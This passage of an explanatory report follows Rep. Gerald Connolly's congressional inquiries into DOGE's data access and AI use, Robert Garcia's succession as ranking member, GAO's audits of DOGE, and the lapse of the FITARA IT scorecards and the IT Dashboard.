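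In April, 48 House Democrats, including Connolly, sent similar questions to OMB. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Don Beyer (2025), added two reported examples. A DOGE staffer who also worked for SpaceX had built an assistant on Grok-2 and hosted it on a personal website. GSA had introduced a chatbot, GSAi, based on models from Anthropic and Meta, and reportedly planned to use it to analyse contracts. The signatories asked OMB to stop all use of AI that lacked FedRAMP or equivalent approval, and not to use AI in decisions to fire civil servants. Beyer, Mike Levin and Stansbury led the letter, according to Nextgov's *House Dems demand DOGE ‘immediately terminate’ unauthorized AI use* (2025). The signatories gave OMB until 25 April to reply.

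### Whistleblowers at the NLRB and Social Security

The April letters had better sources because people inside the agencies had come forward. An IT worker at the NLRB, which handles disputes between employers and unions, reported that data had left its systems after DOGE arrived. OPB's *Democrat calls for probe of DOGE's work at NLRB after NPR story* (2025) described his finding that someone had turned off monitoring tools and disabled controls on insecure mobile devices. Minutes after a DOGE account was created, someone at a Russian internet address tried to log in with its username and password.

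Connolly asked the inspectors general for the NLRB and the Labor Department to investigate. On 1 May, he and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts wrote to the NLRB itself about the possible removal of several gigabytes of data, including personal information about people who had reported unfair labour practices. They pointed out that agency heads must tell Congress about major breaches.

Whistleblowers told the committee that DOGE was trying to combine Social Security Administration records with those of the IRS, the health department and other agencies. Connolly's letter, excerpted in The Jackpot's *Letter From Ranking Member Gerald E. Connolly*, described engineers who tried to build computers with access to several agencies' networks at once. Others reportedly carried backpacks full of laptops, each connected to a different agency. Linking agencies' systems would have weakened security, because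 keeping them separate helps stop an intruder at one agency from reaching the others.

Connolly called data sharing a longstanding goal of both parties and did not object to it in principle. But he feared that DOGE had skipped the public notice or written request that the Privacy Act usually requires when agencies share personal records without consent.

Connolly's last major letter on the subject, on 15 May, six days before he died, concerned the IRS. DOGE reportedly planned a 30-day "hackathon" with the software company Palantir to replace core systems, and the IRS had agreed to give taxpayer data to immigration authorities. In House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Connolly Demands Investigation Into Flagrant Disregard for Taxpayer Privacy* (2025), he contrasted this with FITARA and other bipartisan work on modernising IT.

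### The replies

The most useful reply came from OPM's deputy inspector general, Norbert Vint. On 6 February, Connolly and other Democrats had asked the inspectors general of several agencies to look into DOGE's access. Vint told the committee on 10 March that his office would examine the issues as part of its existing work, which he could do without permission from OPM's leadership.

On 30 April, Connolly wrote again to the agencies that had not answered his 6 March letter, including the departments of Defense, Justice, Education and Homeland Security, and gave them until 14 May to respond. He told each that its "refusal to provide information" indicated that it wanted to conceal its intentions. But agencies can ignore letters from the minority party, and often do, so their silence was poor evidence of what DOGE had done.

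Connolly also made two requests that agencies could less easily ignore. In March, he and Jamie Raskin filed a Freedom of Information Act request for DOGE's records on its handling of data and use of AI. Any requester can sue if the government refuses, and ABC News' *Top House Democrats are seeking DOGE details* called the request a possible step towards legal action. On 14 April, Connolly joined Gary Peters and others in asking GAO to review DOGE's access to sensitive systems. GAO, which has a legal right to agency records, had already agreed to do the work.

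### The resolution of inquiry

On 1 April, Stansbury introduced H.Res. 286, with Connolly among 20 cosponsors. It requested records from Trump on the AI tools DOGE had introduced, the data they used, and any lists of spending or staff that AI had flagged for cuts. The request also covered federal workers' warnings about violations of the Privacy Act or the inventory law.

Resolutions of inquiry are one of the few ways the minority can force a vote. If the committee does not act within 14 legislative days, any member can move to bring the resolution to the House floor. Even a successful resolution might not have produced the documents. House Oversight Democrats' *Resolution of Inquiry* said the resolution would "require" the President to provide them, but the resolution's text only "requested" them.

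Republicans had already defeated an earlier resolution on Musk's conflicts of interest in committee, by five votes. FedScoop's *House Oversight Republicans block Democrats' inquiry into Musk's conflicts of interest* reported that they had to vote twice because of a procedural mistake. On 29 April, the House voted 216 to 208 to stop the 14-day clock for all such resolutions until the end of September, and Republicans said they needed the time for Trump's agenda (The Washington Times, 2025). The House Oversight Committee had put H.Res. 286 on the agenda for a meeting the next day. Open States' *HRES 286* (2025) lists that meeting as the last action on the resolution and shows no vote.

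The House has since extended the ban to January 2027. Speaker Mike Johnson called the resolutions a "nonsensical waste of our time", and a Republican aide argued that both parties had used such tactics. Washington Examiner's *House extends ban on Democrats forcing oversight votes on Trump administration* (2026) confirms that Nancy Pelosi also suspended the automatic trigger when she was Speaker, but only until July 2022. The Republican ban is less unusual given this precedent, but it still removed Democrats' only way to force the whole House to vote on DOGE's use of AI.

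### The case for DOGE's access

The administration argued that DOGE needed to see the data in old systems to find fraud and modernise them. In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data, arguing that separate databases hid waste and duplicate payments. James Comer, the committee's chairman, supported DOGE as an ally against waste and fraud. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia led the committee's new subcommittee on government efficiency.

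The legal defence of DOGE's access was stronger than Connolly's letters suggested. The Privacy Act lets an agency's employees see records they need for their work, and the government told courts that DOGE team members were employees of the agencies where they worked. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff at Social Security use the agency's records while a lawsuit continued. In August an appeals court lifted an injunction covering Education, OPM and the Treasury, reasoning that people modernising an agency's systems could plausibly need broad access to them.

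Data & Society (2025), a research institute, argued that barriers between agencies preserve trust and allow different protections for different kinds of data. Federal health programmes, for instance, must follow medical privacy law, which does not apply to tax records. The administration also argued mainly about whether DOGE staff could see the data, and explained much less about what they did with it afterwards.

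### What later evidence showed

The best support for Connolly's warnings came from Social Security. In August 2025, the agency's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE had copied a database of Americans' Social Security information into a cloud environment without independent security monitoring. The agency replied that the environment was walled off from the internet and that it knew of no breach. Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee then reported an internal assessment of a 35 to 65 per cent chance of a breach with a "catastrophic adverse effect". This estimate was not evidence that anyone had stolen the data.

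In January 2026, the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements in a court filing. It admitted that DOGE team members had shared Social Security data through Cloudflare, an outside service that the Social Security Administration had not approved for the purpose. The agency could not tell exactly what they had shared or whether the data were still there. One member had also emailed a senior DOGE adviser an encrypted file that the agency believed held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. Another had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to look for voter fraud.

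These admissions support Connolly's central claim that DOGE disregarded security rules at Social Security. They do not confirm the backpacks of laptops or a single master database, although the government did link Social Security records to an immigration database in 2025 to check citizenship. In March 2026, The Washington Post reported that the agency's inspector general was investigating a further allegation that a former DOGE engineer had taken copies of sensitive databases. That month House Republicans blocked floor votes on Democrats' inquiries into the matter, according to the Office of Rep. Larson's *Larson Blasts House Republican Vote Blocking Inquiries into ‘DOGE’ Data Theft*.

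The 4 February letter on OPM became an exhibit in a lawsuit by federal employees' unions. In June 2025, Judge Denise Cote found in that case that OPM had probably broken the Privacy Act and bypassed its own security practices when it gave DOGE staff access. Her finding supports the complaint about access, but not the claim about a mysterious server. OPM published a privacy assessment of the email system the day after the letter, and argued in a separate case that the law had not required one for data on federal employees. In August, House Oversight Democrats still described the server as unsecured.

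According to Treasury filings, officials had mistakenly given a DOGE staffer, Marko Elez, the ability to change data in the Secure Payment System, though they found no sign that he had used it. He had also emailed personal information to two GSA officials without the required encryption or approval. This careless handling by an insider was unrelated to the problem in the letter to Trump, an exposed login page that Connolly and his colleagues had found on Shodan.

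A federal judge found in November 2025 that the IRS had probably acted unlawfully when it gave immigration authorities the addresses of about 47,000 people. The NLRB said that it had found no breach and that DOGE had not asked for access. The whistleblower's records point to suspicious activity but do not establish who was responsible.

Later evidence also supports Connolly's claim that DOGE used AI to choose cuts. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had built a tool to pick which Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel, and that it misread the value of some by millions of dollars. Court filings in 2026 showed that DOGE staff had put short descriptions of humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked whether they related to diversity programmes. These cases make the Education Department story more plausible, but they do not show that the department's data went to Inventry.ai.

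The suspicion that Musk had trained Grok on federal data also remains unproven. In September 2025, GSA agreed to let each agency buy the model for 42 cents. The agreement gave xAI a route into government work, but it is not evidence of such training.

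## Robert Garcia's succession and the IT scorecard after Connolly

On 28 April 2025, Connolly announced that his oesophageal cancer had returned, that he would not run again, and that he would soon step back as ranking member. Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts, a senior Democrat on the committee, became acting ranking member. Connolly continued to send letters under his own name until 15 May and died on 21 May. On 24 June, House Democrats elected Robert Garcia of California, a second-term member and former mayor of Long Beach, as ranking member.

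### The two leadership contests

Connolly had won the post only six months earlier, after Jamie Raskin left it to become the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee. In December 2024, Connolly beat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez by 131 votes to 84. Connolly, who was 74, ran on his experience, while supporters of Ocasio-Cortez, who was 35 and far better known, wanted a younger voice against Trump. Ocasio-Cortez then moved to another committee and did not run when the post reopened, according to CBS News' *Rep. Robert Garcia elected ranking member on powerful House Oversight Committee*.

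Garcia, Lynch, Kweisi Mfume of Maryland and Jasmine Crockett of Texas entered the 2025 contest. Mfume and Crockett withdrew on the morning of the vote, and Garcia beat Lynch 150 to 63 in a secret ballot, as Roll Call's *Robert Garcia wins top Democratic spot on Oversight panel* (2025) reported. Age was again the main issue. Garcia was 47 and Crockett 44, while Lynch was 70 and Mfume 76. NOTUS's *Rep. Robert Garcia Wins Top Oversight Job for Democrats* called the race largely a referendum on seniority, which Democrats had traditionally followed when filling such posts.

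Federal IT and AI hardly figured in either contest. FITARA was part of the record Connolly ran on in 2024, but Democrats were mainly choosing who would lead their investigations of Trump. In 2025, the closest Garcia came to the subject was telling reporters that "efficiency is not DOGE" and that real efficiency meant making government work better for constituents. His office's *Congressman Robert Garcia Statement On Election to Ranking Member* (2025) also promised a more efficient government, after first promising to hold Trump accountable for corruption.

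### The June 2025 hearing on AI

Lynch led the committee's Democrats for eight weeks, during which the full committee held its hearing on "The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" on 5 June.

Republicans wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. In the House Oversight Committee's *Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they blamed Biden's "regulation-first approach" for holding the technology back and promised legislation to remove obstacles. Republican members asked mostly about fraud detection, productivity and competition with China. Linda Miller of TrackLight, a fraud-prevention company, advised agencies to buy commercial AI because software they wrote themselves would soon be obsolete. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute cited an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that AI could bring the government up to $532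 billion in productivity gains a year by 2028.

Several of these sources had a commercial interest. Miller's company and Moveworks, whose chief executive also testified, were potential suppliers, and Accenture earns money from installing such systems. Nancy Mace made a better case when she said that 80 per cent of a $100 billion IT budget went on maintaining old systems. Will Hurd had given the same percentage in 2015. GAO's figure covers running all existing systems, including modern ones, so it overstates the cost of obsolete technology, but the share had clearly not fallen much in ten years of FITARA.

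Democrats used the hearing to talk about DOGE. Their witness, security expert Bruce Schneier, warned about the risks of taking data out of agencies and feeding it into AI systems. Lynch moved to subpoena Elon Musk, but Republicans blocked the motion, as they had a similar one from Connolly in February. Marwick and Chen (2025) also argued for caution in their written *Data & Society Statement for the Record*, addressed to Comer and Lynch.

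The two sides were therefore discussing different questions. Republicans were right that agencies could use AI to find improper payments, but this did not answer Schneier's point, because a fraud model needs the sensitive records he wanted to protect. Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, did raise privacy, though he moved on to China in the same question.

### Garcia's inquiries into DOGE

Connolly's inquiry into Social Security data is the one Garcia most clearly continued. After the whistleblower Charles Borges went public in August 2025, Garcia (2025) asked the Social Security Administration's acting inspector general to investigate. He cited Connolly's letters in his footnotes, including one from February 2025 about an OPM proposal to open career CIO posts to political appointees.

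The House Oversight Democrats' press release *Ranking Member Robert Garcia Demands Investigation After DOGE Endangers Social Security Info* (2025) treated it as established that DOGE had illegally moved the records of over 300 million Americans to an insecure server. This was still only Borges's allegation, and the agency disputed it.

Garcia had a stronger case in 2026, after the Justice Department made admissions about DOGE staff at Social Security. He and three other ranking members announced a joint response on 22 January, according to the Office of Rep. John B. Larson (2026). On 9 March he wrote to the Social Security commissioner, the inspector general and former DOGE staff, including Steve Davis, a close associate of Musk and president of his tunnelling firm, the Boring Company. Garcia wanted the former staff to contact the committee and "clarify the facts", according to WBHM's *The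 government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data*.

In the letter to the commissioner, Garcia (2026) pointed out that, according to the Justice Department's filing, a DOGE employee sent a signed "Voter Data Agreement" to a political group on 24 March 2025, the same day a DOGE employee gained access to Social Security data. The timing is a good reason to question the people involved, but it does not show that the group received any data.

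Garcia and two colleagues also wrote to the Public Interest Legal Foundation, a conservative group that litigates over elections, which replied two weeks later (Public Interest Legal Foundation, 2026). Garcia's staff also produced a report on DOGE's cost to taxpayers and harm to public services. IFPTE praised it in *New Report from House Oversight Democrats Highlights Costly DOGE Efforts*, though IFPTE is a union that represents federal workers and not a neutral source.

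These inquiries were narrower than Connolly's AI letters to 24 agencies. Garcia's Social Security letters focused on one agency, where he could cite a named whistleblower and a court filing. That made his questions harder to dismiss, but he mainly asked who had copied or shared data. Connolly's broader question about which AI software DOGE had used, and what information it had entered, remained largely unanswered.

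### GAO's audits

GAO pursued several of Connolly's other questions through audits he and other Democrats had requested. Its April and September 2026 reports covered eight agencies, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The table combines findings from GAO's *DOGE* (2026), its report on the NLRB, and Bracken's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026).

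| Agency | What GAO established | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | DOGE had broad access to three payment systems, and security controls were incomplete | Access after 11 April 2025 and in other parts of the department, which GAO is still examining |
| NLRB | No sign that DOGE staff used the systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025 | What happened in March 2025 |
| Education | Two of six DOGE team members had access to systems | How much access they had, and whether they could alter website content |
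| CFPB | DOGE staff had access to eight systems, and some had privacy or security training | The full extent of the access |
| SEC | Two DOGE staff took privacy and security training | Whether they needed more training to use a contracts system |
| NOAA | Its DOGE team had access to systems | Whether the team followed security rules |
| Small Business Administration, Veterans Affairs | Nothing, because neither responded | Everything GAO asked |

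The NLRB finding does not rebut the whistleblower whom Connolly had supported, because the period GAO reviewed began two days after he made his disclosure to Congress. His allegations concerned DOGE staff who arrived in March. The NLRB said its inspector general was still investigating the allegations.

The silence from Veterans Affairs is the biggest gap for anyone interested in AI, because DOGE used its contract-cancelling tool there. GAO's audits, however, covered access and security and did not test how well DOGE's AI tools worked.

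NOAA's general counsel gave the most significant reason for refusing, arguing that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit at the request of a ranking member. This argument is weak, because the law lets GAO start an evaluation on its own initiative and gives it a right to agency records regardless of who suggested the work. But if other agencies adopted it, the minority would lose one of its few ways to get information that agencies must legally provide. The CFPB, the SEC and the Department of Education instead cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. GAO replied that it had routinely obtained such material in earlier audits and kept it confidential.

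DOGE's temporary organisation expired on 4 July 2026, but the permanent office that housed it did not. GAO pointed out that DOGE teams could continue to work inside agencies.

### No scorecard after September 2024

Other Democrats took over Connolly's IT work. Shontel Brown remained ranking member of the IT subcommittee. The House Oversight Democrats published her opening statements for an April 2025 hearing on modernising federal IT and a 24 June hearing on quantum computing, held the day Garcia won his election.

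James Walkinshaw, Connolly's former chief of staff, won Connolly's seat in a special election in September 2025. As a candidate, he told FedScoop that it was hard to disagree with DOGE's stated mission of efficiency, but he objected to its methods and pointed to FITARA's bipartisan history as an alternative. He later worked on a replacement for the scorecard with Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from a neighbouring district.

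They had to start again because the scorecards had stopped. MeriTalk reported that by December 2025 nobody had issued one since Connolly's in September 2024. In November 2026, Walkinshaw was still asking Congress to bring them back. He blamed the Republican majority, which is fair for the hearings, but Connolly had shown that a ranking member could publish grades without hearings. After his death, Democrats kept up other trackers on their committee website, including an immigration enforcement dashboard and one on the Trump family's digital wealth. They could probably have produced a scorecard too, though they would have needed GAO's help and were unlikely to attract many Trump appointees to a roundtable.

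Although the two parties no longer graded agencies together, they could still agree on IT legislation. In 2026, the House Oversight Committee approved a bill by Subramanyam and William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, to strengthen the council that deals with security risks in federal technology purchases. *Robert Garcia*, FedScoop's page of coverage about him, also lists progress on bills to fund the replacement of old systems and to make agencies review their software purchases.

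FedRAMP, the subject of Connolly's other IT law, was also in difficulty. Its director said in September 2025 that the programme had 28 employees after losing more than 50 in a year, and its budget had fallen from $22 million to $11 million even as it tried to approve more cloud services. Walkinshaw called the cuts indiscriminate and said Congress could not fairly grade the programme until it had enough money to function. Subramanyam doubted that it could monitor even the services it had already approved.

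### The end of the IT Dashboard

The scorecard was also losing its main source of data. In April 2026 the federal CIO, Greg Barbaccia, announced that OMB would retire the IT Dashboard, which he called "a costly, inefficient process". The existing data stayed online. OMB promised a simpler system but gave no date. It told agencies to focus in the meantime on data that the law requires.

In October, GAO reported that many of the dashboard's risk ratings had been too optimistic. GAO's *IT Dashboard* compared CIOs' April 2025 ratings of 53 investments with the projects' own risk documents. GAO agreed with the CIO on 27, saw more risk in 24 and less in two. GAO chose which investments to examine, so the proportions may not hold for the whole government. But if CIOs had merely been careless, their errors would probably have been more evenly split between too much risk and too little.

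One cause was that 21 of the 53 ratings were out of date by the agencies' own rules. This exposes a weakness in the last scorecard, which had given nearly every agency an A for investment evaluation without checking whether the ratings were right or met OMB's quarterly schedule.

GAO made 17 recommendations to nine agencies. *CIOs often underestimated investment risks on IT dashboard, GAO says* (Bracken, 2026) reports that five agencies accepted all of theirs, while Commerce and Defense disagreed. Homeland Security agreed to update its ratings on time but rejected the recommendation to make them more accurate.

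### The incoming majority

Democrats won the House on 3 November 2026, and Garcia is expected to become the committee's chair in January 2027. His election-night statement was two words, "Lawyer up." The introduction to it in House Oversight Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Statement After Democrats Secure Majority* (2026) listed his targets as the Trump family, corporate corruption, abuses by the immigration authorities and the Epstein files, but did not mention federal IT or AI. *Democrats Vow 'Day One' Epstein Hearings if They Flip House* (Neukam, 2026) reported that in June he had also previewed an investigation of cuts to the federal workforce. That investigation could bring the committee back to DOGE.

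Within about two weeks of the election, Garcia had written to 12 people close to Trump about future investigations of the administration and the family's business dealings (CBS News, *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump*). He ties this agenda to living costs, saying that people cannot afford petrol, groceries and rent because the Trumps are "ripping off the American people" (Beeton 2026, *House Democrats' Sweeping Anti-Corruption Agenda*). Connolly investigated the administration too, but he had also wanted the full committee to hold FITARA hearings.

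Walkinshaw is trying to bring back those hearings. In June 2026 he set out plans to revive IT oversight, examine the administration's contracting and push for AI policy (Kelley, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmaker warns of administration's 'fetishization' of Silicon Valley startups*). *Walkinshaw wants congressional oversight to include FITARA reboot* (Wakeman, 2026), published six days after the election, reported his call for the new majority to restore the scorecards as part of rebuilding the government after DOGE. Dille, Robles and colleagues also expected the new Congress to return to FITARA (2026, *What the midterm results mean for federal tech policy*).

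In December 2025, Walkinshaw proposed reviving the scorecard with the categories that were still relevant and stronger ones for AI and cybersecurity. Ideally, he said, Congress would also require agencies by law to compile the data. With the dashboard being discontinued, this requirement has become the most important part of his plan, because the committee can restart hearings on its own but cannot grade agencies on data that nobody collects. It is also the hardest part to achieve, since it needs a new law and probably Trump's signature.

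Subramanyam said lawmakers must first agree on what they want from federal IT, and gave the share of work going to small businesses as an example. They would need to make the same kind of decision for an AI category, which could reward agencies for the number of AI uses they adopt or for completing safeguards on high-impact uses.
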